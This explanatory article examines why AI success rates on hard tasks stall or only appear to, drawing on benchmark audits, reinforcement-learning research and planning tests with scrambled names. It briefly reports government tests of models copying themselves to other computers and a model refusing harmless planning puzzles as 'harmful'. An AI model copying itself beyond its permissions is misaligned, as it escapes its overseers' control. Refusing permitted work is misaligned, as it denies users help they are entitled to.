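# Hard tasks on which occasional AI successes did not become reliable competence

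## When has an AI success rate stalled, and when does it only look stalled?

Developers train large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, on a very large body of text to predict the next word. The models then write by making that prediction repeatedly. Chance usually plays some part in which word comes out, so a model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on another. Researchers therefore describe a model's ability at a task by its success rate, the share of attempts that are correct. A success rate can stay near zero for years and then climb within months, or it can climb partway and stop. These two patterns are hard to tell apart while they are happening, and some apparent stalls have come from faults in the test.

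Most of the strongest systems are now reasoning models, which are language models trained to write out intermediate work before answering. In *2 big questions for AI progress in 2025-2026*, the policy researcher Helen Toner describes how this training works. The model writes a chain of steps towards solving a problem, and an update then makes that sort of chain more likely if the answer was right and less likely if it was wrong. This is a form of reinforcement learning, which is training that makes a model's rewarded outputs more likely. It needs a verdict on every answer. For sums and computer code, the verdict can come from an automatic checker, a program that decides whether an answer is right without human judgement.

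Many models can also use tools during a task, such as a calculator, a web search or a program they have just written. An agent is a model that uses tools over many steps to work through a task. The harness, also called a "scaffold", is the software around the model that feeds it inputs, keeps its notes and carries out its actions.

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems with a rule for scoring them. Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* defines a task as one problem with set inputs and success criteria, a trial as one attempt at a task, and a grader as whatever scores the result, which may be a program, another language model or a person.

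### From rare success to reliable success

The expectation being tested is that models will soon reliably complete tasks they now complete in a few per cent of attempts. In a June 2026 talk, Kevin Weil, a former vice president of science at OpenAI, said that models "go very quickly from zero to 5 or 10% to 60 or 80%", as reported in a16z speedrun's *OpenAI's Kevin Weil on the Future of Scientific Discovery*. He allowed six to twelve months for the second jump.

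The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* gives results from two years of government testing. In late 2023, the best models finished fewer than 5% of software tasks that would take an expert an hour or more; by mid-2025, they finished over 40%. Success on tests of whether a model could copy itself to other computers rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025. The evaluation group METR tracks the length of task that a model can finish about half the time. In *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), METR found no domain in which progress was clearly slower than exponential.

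All of these figures, including Weil's, are well short of reliability. A model is reliable at a task when it is right nearly every time, even when the wording, the names or the size of the problem change. The expectation therefore combines two claims, that rare successes become common and that common successes become dependable, and the figures above concern only the first. The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan doubted the second in a 2025 conversation published by Asterisk, *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* He saw no sign that more computing power would make agents reliable without new ideas.

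How a result is reported can blur the two claims further. Suppose a model solves a problem in 5% of attempts. In 50 attempts, it has about a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, which is enough for an announcement that the model "can" solve the problem. But someone who needs one answer and cannot tell a good attempt from a bad one still has only a 5% chance of getting a correct answer. Even at higher success rates, repeated success is much less likely than a single success. Anthropic calculates that an agent with a 75% success rate has only a 42% chance of passing three trials in a row.

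### Three patterns

A task has stalled if, across at least three model generations and under comparable tests, success on it stayed low, fragile or below the level needed for practical use. Each of these three patterns requires different evidence.

The simplest pattern is a success rate that stays near zero, with one generation of models after another failing almost every attempt. On a multiple-choice test with four options, the floor is 25%, because guessing earns that much. However, Anthropic warns that with today's best models, no success in a hundred trials is usually a sign of a broken task. A low plateau also differs from saturation, where the best models score so close to the maximum that the test no longer separates them. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) uses "stagnation" only for top models that tie at a low score.

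Fragile success, where a model does well on the familiar form of a task but worse when its surface changes and the underlying problem stays the same, is harder to see because it takes a second measurement on the altered version. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* for 15 models released over about two years. They reworded each task five ways, with changes like "end my plan" for "cancel my subscription", and divided the score on the reworded tasks by the score on the originals. The results varied considerably between models. Most models coped well when the experimenters made a tool time out or return an error, yet many of the same models did worse on paraphrased tasks.

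The remaining pattern is a success rate that rises a long way and then levels off below what the use requires. No single percentage counts as "reliable" for every task. Rabanser and colleagues point out that an agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may make a good assistant, because a person checks its work, but would be unacceptable running alone. For comparison, they cite an American aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours.

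Rabanser and colleagues also report that overall reliability improved only a little over those two years while accuracy rose. Their reliability measures are deliberately separate from the success rate, so this isn't quite a stall in the sense used here. The consistency score for a task, for example, is $(2p-1)^2$, where $p$ is the share of repeated runs that succeed. An agent that fails every run scores a perfect 1, and if it improves until it succeeds half the time, its score falls to 0. A reliability index can therefore stay flat while agents succeed more often. The small improvement does show, however, that the gains in accuracy had not made the agents dependable.

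### What a fair comparison needs

To call a task stalled, one has to compare scores over time. The later models must face the same items as the earlier ones, with the same tools and the same grader. The models should belong to comparable tiers, so that a company's largest model stands beside its previous largest and not beside its cheap small one. And the comparison should span at least three generations. Two generations give a single difference, which a weak release or plain luck can explain: on the 26 airline tasks that Rabanser and colleagues used from one customer-service benchmark, a single task is worth almost four percentage points. (They had dropped the other 24 of the original 50 because an earlier audit found errors in them.)

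A false stall can appear when any of these conditions is not met. Wrong answer keys are probably the most common cause. MMLU is a multiple-choice exam that covers dozens of school and professional subjects. The newsletter Understanding AI lists scores of 32.4% for GPT-2, 43.9% for GPT-3, 86.4% for GPT-4, 88.7% for GPT-4o in 2024 and 90.2% for GPT-4.1 in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model that answers correctly cannot score much above 93%. The last three scores are close to that limit, which makes progress look stalled. A multiplication test discussed later also had a faulty answer key.

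Something similar happened to SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix reported bugs in real software. The best score rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports OpenAI's investigation into whether the models or the test were responsible. OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed, 27.6% of the set, and found that at least 59.4% of those had tests that reject working solutions. This means about 16% of the whole benchmark is defective, so the highest score a model could earn legitimately is near 84%. The audit also found that some problems and their solutions had leaked into training data. Leakage inflates scores, so by the end neither the scores nor their rate of improvement meant much.

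Graders can also be wrong in mundane ways. Claude Opus 4.5 first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing published research results. An Anthropic researcher then noticed that the grader was rejecting "96.12" when the answer key had "96.124991…", that some instructions were ambiguous, and that some tasks had random outcomes nobody could reproduce exactly. The same model scored 95% after those faults were fixed and it was run with a less restrictive harness. Because both changes were made together, we can't tell from these two scores how much each contributed.

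Bad answer keys can also hide failure. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) cleaned up samples from fifteen older benchmarks that most people regarded as finished. Researchers had dismissed errors on the last few per cent of questions as noise and moved on. On most of the benchmarks, more than half of the models' apparent mistakes were faults in the questions or keys. But even after the cleaning, on most of them, no model available in January 2025 got everything right. Several models failed to work out that when someone stirs coffee with a pen and "it" gets full of ink, "it" is the coffee.

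Replacing benchmarks once models do well on them can also make progress look stalled. According to Vendrow and colleagues, a benchmark is usually introduced when models score below 50% and replaced with a harder one after scores rise to 90 or 95%. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that most benchmarks go through this cycle within years or even months. Anyone who looks up "the AI score in mathematics" every year may find a low number each time, because the tests have moved from primary-school word problems to graduate-level mathematics.

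Limits on how many words a model may write or how many actions it may take can also hold a score down, because a long task fails when the model reaches the limit, even if it could have finished with more. *Odysseys* (2026), a benchmark of long web-browsing tasks, ordinarily stops an agent after 100 steps. On 200 hard tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 completed about 44% under that limit and 76.5% when the limit was raised to 200 steps. The limit doesn't explain every failure, since about 14% of the tasks would still have failed even if every run that hit the higher limit had gone on to succeed.

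Changing only the harness can also shift a model's score on SWE-bench Verified, by up to 11% for GPT-5 and up to 15% for Kimi K2 Thinking, according to the research group Epoch AI. Both shifts are larger than the six-month rise that prompted OpenAI's audit. Epoch substantially upgraded its own harness in February 2026, according to its *SWE-bench Verified* page, so scores from before and after that date are not directly comparable.

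Mixing small and large models can make progress look larger or smaller than it is. A new small model may show no improvement over an old large one. In Rabanser and colleagues' sample, the Anthropic models are, in order of release, two from the small Haiku line, one from the middle Sonnet line and two from the large Opus line. Because the later models are also larger, the sample would tend to overstate progress in accuracy. It may understate progress in consistency, since Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models often behave as consistently as larger ones or more so.

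Finally, a success rate depends on which attempts are counted. In *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs*, Pai and Xian (2026) had a model compute MD5, a kind of digital fingerprint of a text, through 196 tool calls that each depend on the ones before. With one hosting provider, 21 of the 34 runs that ended in an answer were correct (62%). Another 71 runs never gave an answer, and counting them as failures lowers the rate to 20%. Some of the 71 were development runs that the experimenters had aborted, so the fair figure lies between the two.

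### Why many easy steps make a hard task

Those 196 calls raise a difficulty that comes from arithmetic alone. Take a procedure of $n$ steps in which every step must be right. The chance of finishing is the chance that step one is right, times the chance that step two is right given that step one was, and so on to the end. Assume that the model has the same per-step accuracy $p$ throughout, that an error at one step makes an error at another neither more nor less likely, and that the model never repairs a mistake. Then every factor in the product is $p$, and

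$$P(\text{all } n \text{ steps right}) = p^n.$$

With $p$ = 0.99 and $n$ = 196 this gives 0.14, so a model that gets each step right 99 times in 100 would complete the whole fingerprint about one time in seven. At one error per hundred steps, a run of 196 steps contains about two errors on average, and a run with none is unusual.

By the same formula, a model needs a per-step accuracy of $p = s^{1/n}$ to finish an $n$-step procedure with probability $s$. For 90% success over 100 steps, that is $0.9^{1/100}$, or about 0.999, which means about one error in a thousand steps. Solving for length gives $n = \ln s / \ln p$. *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (2025) uses this relation to argue that small gains in step accuracy can produce large gains in the length of task a model can finish.

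| Per-step accuracy | Success over 10 steps | Over 100 steps | Over 196 steps | Longest procedure finished at least half the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 0.6% | 0.004% | 13 steps |
| 99% | 90% | 37% | 14% | 68 steps |
| 99.9% | 99% | 90% | 82% | 692 steps |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99% | 98% | 6,931 steps |

The 196-step column shows how a success rate can look stalled while the model is improving. A model that goes from 90% to 95% accuracy per step has halved its errors, but its success rate on the full task is still practically zero. Two further improvements, to 99% and then 99.9% per step, raise that rate to 82%.

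Real models do not meet the assumptions. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) gave agents chains of up to 20 linked software operations. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the segments when tested on them individually, which predicts about 35% for a full chain, but it passed 72.7%. Part of the gap arises because the chain's grader skips some of the earlier checks. Another likely reason is that an agent that passes the early segments of a chain tends to pass the later ones. One mistake can also cause further errors, and then the formula may predict too high a score. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on long tasks, treats independent errors as a useful baseline that experiments have not confirmed as a law. With that baseline, an observed score can be compared with $p^n$, and a large difference in either direction needs explaining.

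The best-known candidates for a real stall come from quite different kinds of work. One is the obfuscated task, a planning problem in which unrelated words or random strings replace the meaningful names but the logic stays the same. Others are long addition and multiplication without a calculator, and long procedures made up of easy steps. Another is hallucination, a false or unsupported statement presented as fact. It occurs in summaries, long answers and computer code, as well as in answers to factual questions, where the alternative is abstention (declining to answer, or saying that one does not know). The last two, telling the time from a picture of a clock and counting the things in a picture, are visual tasks that most children can do.

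## Why would a rare success be expected to become reliable?

A model that solves a problem in 2% of attempts can produce a correct solution, and the remaining difficulty is to get one every time. One way is to make many attempts and either have an automatic checker pick out a correct one or take the most common answer. A developer can also train the model on its own successes, or train a larger model on more data. These four usual methods all work on some tasks, and when each one fails is fairly well understood.

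### Many attempts and an automatic checker

If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, then all $k$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^k$. The chance of at least one success is therefore

$$1-(1-p)^k.$$

If each attempt has a 2% chance of success ($p$) and the model makes 100 independent attempts ($k$), the chance of at least one correct answer is about 87%. But the hundred attempts contain only two correct answers on average, and a checker has to find them.

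In *Large Language Monkeys*, Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) had models make many attempts at each bug in SWE-bench Lite, a benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, and checked the attempts with each project's own tests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt at each and 56% with 250 attempts. The best single-attempt system at the time fixed 43%.

The gain can also be far smaller than the formula predicts. The small model Gemma-2B solved 0.02% of competitive programming problems with one attempt. From that figure, the formula predicts about 86% after 10,000 attempts, but the actual result was 7.1%. The prediction was too high because the formula describes a single problem, while 0.02% is an average over many. *When More Sampling Hurts* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) proves that the formula gives only an upper limit when problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a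 model averages 2% on a benchmark. If it has a 2% chance on every problem, a hundred attempts will solve 87% of them. If it always solves 2% of the problems and never solves the rest, a hundred attempts will still solve 2%. A low score alone doesn't distinguish these cases, and the model has rare successes to build on only in the first.

Checkers are also scarce outside programming, formal proof and problems with known answers, and those that exist make mistakes. Suppose a checker accepts every correct answer and 2% of the wrong ones. If 2% of 10,000 attempts are correct, it will accept 200 correct answers and 196 wrong ones. Only about half of the accepted answers are right, and more attempts will not change that proportion. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) therefore measures a checker's errors before deciding how far to rely on it.

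### Many attempts and a vote

Without a checker, the simplest method is to return the most common answer. This works only if the right answer comes up more often than any wrong one. Suppose a model gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, with the rest scattered over many other errors. A vote among 100 attempts is then right only about 11% of the time, which is worse than a single attempt. A vote among 1,000 is practically never right, because the most common wrong answer is more likely to win as the number of attempts grows.

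If the success rate stays at 30% but the errors are split equally among seven wrong answers, at 10% each, a vote among 100 attempts is right more than 99% of the time. The success rate is the same in both cases, so we can't predict from it whether voting will help.

Real models show both patterns. Bay and Yearick analysed 256 answers from a small Llama model to each of 500 competition mathematics problems. A single answer was right about 27% of the time, and at least one of the 256 was right on 88% of the problems. Voting, which selects the most common answer, was right on 45% of the problems, a level it reached with about 64 answers. On more than half of the problems that voting got right, most of the model's answers were wrong, but the errors were so varied that the right answer was still the most common.

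Voting is therefore least useful for the rarest successes. At a 2% success rate, the right answer can win only if the errors are spread over at least 50 different wrong answers, none of them as common as 2%. On a yes-or-no question, voting helps only when the model is already right more than half the time. (Voting on each step of a long procedure is a separate technique, which comes up later.)

Another option is a reward model, a second model trained to score answers. It can do better than a vote, but often not by much. Brown and colleagues found that 100 attempts included a correct answer for 82.9% of mathematics problems, and 10,000 attempts did for 98.44%. Over the same range, the largest gain from voting or reward models was from 40.50% to 41.41%. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) reports a similar gap. When a model's single most probable answer to a hard geometry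 problem was wrong, 16 sampled answers included the right one 79% of the time. Yet one selection method closed only about an eighth of the gap between majority voting and perfect selection. *Inference-Time Amplification of Weak Reasoning Models* (2026) explains that, in general, extra samples make a good answer more likely to appear but don't indicate which answer is good.

### Training on the successes

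Reinforcement learning uses the checker during training, so that the finished model needs fewer attempts. Many researchers use a version called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO). The model makes a group of attempts at one problem, and the checker gives each attempt a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. The algorithm then compares each reward with the average for the group. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, give the formula for this comparison, the "advantage" of attempt $i$:

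$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma_r + \epsilon}$$

Here $r_i$ is the reward for the attempt, $\bar{r}$ is the group's average reward, $\sigma_r$ is the standard deviation of the rewards, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The update makes attempts with a positive advantage more likely and attempts with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. If 32 of 64 attempts succeed, each success has an advantage of about +1 and each failure about −1. If only one succeeds, its advantage is about +7.9 and each failure's is about −0.13, so the lone success has a large effect on the model.

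If all 64 attempts fail, however, every reward is 0 and so is the average. Every advantage is then 0, so the model learns nothing from the rewards on that problem. How often this happens depends on the success rate and the size of the group.

| Success rate per attempt | Groups of 8 with at least one success | Groups of 64 with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 1% | 8% | 47% |
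| 0.1% | 0.8% | 6% |
| 0.01% | 0.08% | 0.6% |

At a 1% success rate, nearly half the groups of 64 attempts contain a success to learn from. At 0.1%, only about one in 16 does, and at 0.01%, about one in 160. Each success that the model learns from makes further successes likelier, so more of the later groups contain one. This is one way the success rate on a task can stay near zero for a long time and then rise quickly.

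The training signal also weakens as the success rate approaches 100%. When all the attempts in a group succeed, every reward equals the average and the advantages are again zero. At a 99% success rate, this happens in 92% of groups of eight. Training is therefore slow to remove the last few failures, which are the ones that matter for reliability.

All this assumes there is a usable way to check answers. It also matters which behaviour training rewards. For example, training can reward a model for abstaining when it does not know the answer.

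### Larger models and more data

Larger models trained on more data generally succeed more often, and the improvement is sometimes predictable. Brown and colleagues cite a finding from OpenAI's GPT-4 technical report that the average logarithm of the success rate on coding problems follows a power law in the computing power used for training. If the same relation held for a single problem with success rate $p$, each increase in computing power by a certain fixed factor would halve $-\ln p$, and so replace $p$ with its square root. A 5% success rate would then rise to 22%, 47%, 69%, 83% and 91% in five such steps. This fits Weil's remark that models go quickly from 5 or 10% to 60 or 80%. But the gains shrink as the rate approaches reliability, and the fifth step adds only eight points.

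Making a model larger may not make up for material missing from its training data. Brown and colleagues tested eight Pythia models, the largest with about 170 times as many parameters (adjustable numbers) as the smallest. None solved a single competitive programming problem, even with 10,000 attempts at each. Brown and colleagues suspect that the training data contained too little code. On mathematics problems, one of the smaller models solved 0.27% with one attempt at each and 57% with 10,000.

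An experiment on multiplication shows how including some worked examples in the training data can produce the rare successes that reinforcement learning needs. Tsilivis, Malach and colleagues (2025), in *How Reinforcement Learning After Next-Token Prediction Facilitates Learning*, trained small language models from scratch to multiply two numbers of equal length. Most training examples gave only the question and the answer, while a minority also showed every step of the method children learn at school. When 25% of the examples showed the steps, accuracy on five-digit numbers stayed near zero throughout ordinary training, then rose quickly to about 100% after a switch to reinforcement learning. Accuracy jumped similarly when 10% of the examples showed the steps.

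The near-zero score came partly from how the experimenters scored the model. They always took the most probable next token (a word, part of a word or, here, a digit), which led to an immediate guess. When they instead drew tokens at random, weighted by probability, accuracy in some runs roughly matched the share of worked examples, because the model wrote out the working about that often and got the right answer when it did. Reinforcement learning then rewarded the worked answers almost exclusively, since a guess at the product of two five-digit numbers is almost never right.

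Tsilivis and colleagues work out the arithmetic for a simpler task, deciding whether a product of +1s and −1s is positive or negative. Worked answers are always right and guesses are right half the time, so keeping only correct answers for training discards half the guesses and doubles the odds of a worked answer each round. If worked answers start at 1% of outputs, they pass one third after six rounds. The most probable output then switches from a guess to a worked answer, and measured accuracy jumps from chance to 100%.

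More data of the same mixture was a poor substitute for reinforcement learning. On the sign task with 50 numbers, a model trained without reinforcement learning was still guessing after about ten million examples, though with 11 or 12 numbers, longer training was eventually enough. Reinforcement learning also had a limit. When only 10% of the seven-digit multiplication examples showed the working, the model failed to learn the method in any of three runs, so there were no successes to reward.

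### Does reinforcement learning add abilities?

Researchers disagree about whether reinforcement learning can give a model new abilities or only makes it use existing ones more reliably. Much of the evidence uses pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in $k$ attempts. Pass@1 is the ordinary success rate, and pass@256 roughly measures how many of the problems the model can solve at all. Training that raises pass@1 but not pass@256 has probably only made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

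In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) followed Qwen2.5-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, through training on difficult mathematics problems.

| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | New problems, pass@1 | New problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
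| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

The success rate rose a great deal, while the range of solvable problems shrank slightly. On one 30-problem competition, a trained model solved 19 problems at least once, and the untrained "base" model solved the same 19 and four others. Because the base model might have guessed some answers in hundreds of attempts, Yue and colleagues read the solutions to the hardest problems by hand. On a set of school mathematics problems, the base model had at least one valid solution for 24 of the 25 they examined. They also found that distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's solutions, extended the range of problems the model could solve.

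Two later experiments partly support this view. In *Select and Improve*, Krishnamurthy, Huang and Rajaraman (2026) taught a small model two ways of solving arithmetic puzzles, working forwards and working backwards, each suited to a different kind of puzzle. At first the model chose between them at random. Through reinforcement learning on longer puzzles, it learned which to use and solved at least 95% of new puzzles of that length. Models that knew only one method levelled off at about 50 or 60%, and no new method appeared.

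In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) had a base model write solutions to 120 competition problems, but used the trained model's preferred token wherever the two models' first choices differed. This changed only about 4% of the tokens, yet accuracy rose from 10.0% to 18.4%, close to the trained model's 19.3%. Just forcing the base model to begin with "Alright" raised accuracy to 13.2%. The base model evidently had most of the ability already. However, using the base model's own first choice where the two disagreed gave only 14.7%, so training had contributed some decisions that the base model would not usually make.

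The best evidence that reinforcement learning can add abilities comes from *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (Abdulsalam, Patel and Saxe, 2026). The researchers trained a model from scratch on puzzles about shortening strings of letters by fixed rules, so they knew everything it had seen. The harder puzzles were too long to solve one rule at a time within the permitted length. On the two hardest levels, the base model solved none of 32 puzzles in 1,024 attempts each. After reinforcement learning, it could reliably solve puzzles at those levels within 16 attempts. It had learned shortcuts that combine several rules. For example, if "ae" becomes "c" and "bc" becomes "a", then "bae" can become "a" in one step. The researchers could check every step and verify that the shortcuts were valid, which rules out guessing as the explanation. They found a similar effect when they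 trained Qwen3-4B, an existing language model, to simplify logic circuits.

The training puzzles did not include the two hardest levels, and 60% of them were short enough to solve by the ordinary rules. The model could therefore earn rewards on easy puzzles and then use the same shortcuts on hard ones. Comparing successes with failures also helped. When the experimenters trained a second model only on its own successful attempts, that model copied the invalid steps in them and stopped improving sooner.

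Yuan, Chen and colleagues, in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, also conclude that models can learn new skills by combining old ones. They taught a model individual functions without their combinations, and it then learned to combine them through reinforcement learning. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) argues that a model that practices solvable sub-tasks can learn longer solutions that the base model never produced. But in *OMEGA* (2025), models that had mastered two mathematical skills separately usually failed on problems that needed both, and accuracy stayed near zero on most problems that called for a new strategy. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) recommends training on the combined tasks, because this also improves the separate skills.

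*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) proposes asking what the model could do before training, which makes these results easier to reconcile. If the model already produces complete solutions occasionally, reinforcement learning can make them more frequent. If it has mastered every part of the task but rarely combines them, whether it improves depends on whether it ever earns a reward. If it lacks some of the parts, it needs other training first. In Qu's tests on three small models, some versions that performed every part reliably still failed to improve, because they never produced a complete solution during training. A modest number of worked examples of combining the parts was enough for them to improve.

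Cai and colleagues found much the same with five larger models. Ordinary reinforcement learning lowered pass@256 by 0.5 points on average. They then added three rounds of training in which a stronger model supplied worked solutions to a few problems at or just beyond the limit of what each model could solve. After these rounds, pass@256 was 9.8 points higher than the base models' score.

The dispute matters less for a task on which a model already succeeds in 5% of attempts, because both sides expect reinforcement learning to make such successes more frequent if there is a checker. The model can still be far from reliable after this training. Yue and colleagues compared six reinforcement learning algorithms on the 7-billion-parameter model. With all six, the trained model's success rate in a single attempt stayed more than 40 percentage points below the base model's success rate when it was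 allowed 256 attempts.

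## Can models plan when the names in a problem are scrambled?

In AI research, planning means finding a sequence of actions that leads from a starting situation to a goal. A program can check a proposed plan one action at a time, which provides the automatic checking that reinforcement learning needs. Yet from 2022 until late 2024, language models failed almost every planning problem in which researchers had replaced meaningful names with unrelated words. By 2026, on much harder problems, the best model did nearly as well with scrambled names as with ordinary ones.

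### A problem with three blocks

In classical planning, the simplest kind, every action has a fixed and known result. A state is the set of facts true at one moment. Each action has preconditions, the facts that must be true before it can happen, and effects, the facts it makes true or false. The best-known example is Blocksworld, which has a table, some blocks and a hand that can hold one block. A block is "clear" if nothing is on top of it and the hand is not holding it.

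| Action | Possible when | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, X is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds X | X is on the table, X is clear, hand is empty |
| Put down X | Hand holds X | X is on the table, X is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds X |
| Stack X on Y | Hand holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds X, Y is clear |
| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty | Hand holds X, Y is clear | X is on Y, X is clear, hand is empty |

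Kokel, Katz and colleagues (2025), in *ACPBench Hard*, write these rules compactly. An action $a$ is possible in a state $s$ if $\mathit{pre}(a) \subseteq s$, meaning that all its preconditions are among the current facts. It then leads to the state

$$(s \setminus \mathit{del}(a)) \cup \mathit{add}(a),$$

which is the old set of facts without those the action makes false, plus those it makes true.

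Suppose block C is on block A, A and B are on the table, and the goal is to have A on B and B on C. The shortest plan takes six actions and starts by moving C to the table. Putting B on C first would achieve half the goal, but B would have to come off again to free A, which is at the bottom of the pile.

A plan validator is a program that checks a plan by simulating it. It starts from the initial facts and goes through the actions in order, checking each action's preconditions and then updating the facts. After the last action, it checks whether the goal holds. If a plan for this problem began with "pick up A", the validator would reject it at that step because A is not clear. Many researchers use a validator called VAL.

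To disguise the problem, replace every name consistently, either with unrelated words or with random strings:

| Step | Original | Unrelated words | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | unstack C from A | feast C A | xk4q p7 m2 |
| 2 | put down C | succumb C | w9zt p7 |
| 3 | pick up B | attack B | j3vd r5 |
| 4 | stack B on C | overcome B C | h8nb r5 p7 |
| 5 | pick up A | attack A | j3vd m2 |
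| 6 | stack A on B | overcome A B | h8nb m2 r5 |

The facts get new names too. "C is on A" might become "C craves A", and "the hand is empty" might become "harmony". The model still receives the full rules, for example that "attack B" is possible only when "harmony" is true. *AlgoPilot* (2026) describes such a test as one in which the model must infer what the actions mean from their preconditions and effects alone.

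Scrambling the names does not affect a search program. Breadth-first search, the simplest method, lists every action that is possible in the starting state, works out where each one leads, and repeats this from the new states until it reaches the goal. It only checks whether the symbols in a precondition match symbols in the current state, and consistent renaming preserves every match. The three-block problem has 22 possible states under any set of names, and a five-block problem has 866. With ten blocks there are about 105 million, so practical planners also estimate how far each state is from the goal. One way to do this is to assume that actions never make anything false. Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) found in *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* that this estimate has a rank correlation of 0.93 with the length of the shortest plan. The estimate depends only on the rules,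 so renaming does not change it.

### PlanBench and Mystery Blocksworld

Researchers at Arizona State University introduced PlanBench, a set of planning tests, in 2022. They then tried each new model on the same 600 Blocksworld problems, which have three to five blocks and need 2 to 16 actions. Mystery Blocksworld has the same problems, disguised with unrelated words. *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) reports the results up to September 2024. The table gives each model's better score from two prompts, one with a solved example and one without.

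| Model | Solved with original names (of 600) | Solved with unrelated words (of 600) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 210 | 26 |
| GPT-4o | 213 | 5 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 356 | 8 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 346 | 19 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 376 | 21 |
| o1-preview | 587 | 317 |

No standard language model reached 5% on the disguised problems. GPT-4's 26 was the best result, and the newer GPT-4o did worse. Without a solved example, most of the models solved none at all. (Gemini 1.5 Pro has no score because it refused to answer, stating that a reply would be harmful.)

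OpenAI's o1-preview, an early reasoning model, solved 52.8% of Mystery Blocksworld problems. Because that test had been public for some time, Valmeekam and colleagues also made a new version that used random strings as names. Earlier models had scored zero on the new version, while o1-preview solved 37.3% of it. The researchers also changed the prompt format, so the further drop may not come from the new names alone.

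This partial success was fragile in other ways. o1-preview's score fell from 97.8% to 23.6% on 110 larger problems with ordinary names, which had 6 to 20 blocks and needed at least 20 actions. On 100 problems that no plan can solve, it recognised 27 as unsolvable and wrote a full but impossible plan for 54. In the random-string version, it recognised only 16% of the unsolvable problems and wrongly declared 11.5% of the solvable ones impossible.

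Running o1-preview was also expensive, at about $42 per hundred problems compared with $1.80 for GPT-4. The classical planner Fast Downward solved all 600 problems in every version, taking about a quarter of a second each on a personal computer.

### Do models retrieve plans or search for them?

Subbarao Kambhampati, who leads the Arizona State group, argued that standard language models do not plan at all. In his view, they perform "approximate retrieval", assembling something that looks like a plan from similar text in their training data. In a 2023 essay for Communications of the ACM, he compared this to how job candidates answer the interview question about why manhole covers are round. The first candidates to hear it had to work out an answer, but later ones may have studied lists of interview questions.

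He scrambles the names to distinguish planning from retrieval. The internet has plenty of text about stacking blocks and almost none about objects that crave each other. A system that searches through states does equally well on both versions, while one that retrieves familiar text should fail on the disguised version, as the standard models did.

A further experiment supported him. Language models translate well between different ways of writing the same thing. If a model could also plan, then giving it the key to the scrambled names should bring its score nearly back to normal, because it could translate the problem, solve it and translate the plan back. Valmeekam and colleagues put the key in the prompt, and GPT-4 still scored only 10%.

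The collapse in scores does not show whether a model cannot reason step by step or does so unreliably. A model that keeps track of the blocks but makes more mistakes with unfamiliar names would also do much worse on whole plans. If plans take ten actions and errors are independent, Llama 3.1's 63% corresponds to about 95% accuracy per action, and its 3.5% with scrambled names to about 72%. The error rate would still rise from about one in twenty actions to more than one in four, so the names clearly mattered a lot.

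Performance also falls further as more names are scrambled. Debnath and colleagues renamed a growing share of the actions and facts in 40 small problems and gave each version to Qwen 2.5-72B, a standard model from 2024. It solved 67.5% with the original names, 47.5% with half replaced and 40% with all replaced. With only 40 problems, the intermediate figures are rough. The model never declined to answer, and its additional failures were plans with malformed or impossible actions.

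Kambhampati's argument was about standard language models. When o1-preview appeared, his group described it as an approximate reasoner and earlier models as approximate retrievers. They still recommended pairing a language model with a validator, because neither kind of model guarantees a correct plan.

### The test on 360 new problems

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp ran the most thorough later test in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners* (2025), which they revised in May 2026 to cover newer models. They generated 45 new problems in each of eight domains (types of planning problem) from the 2023 International Planning Competition. These problems are far harder than PlanBench's. The Blocksworld problems have up to 477 blocks, and some need plans of more than a thousand actions.

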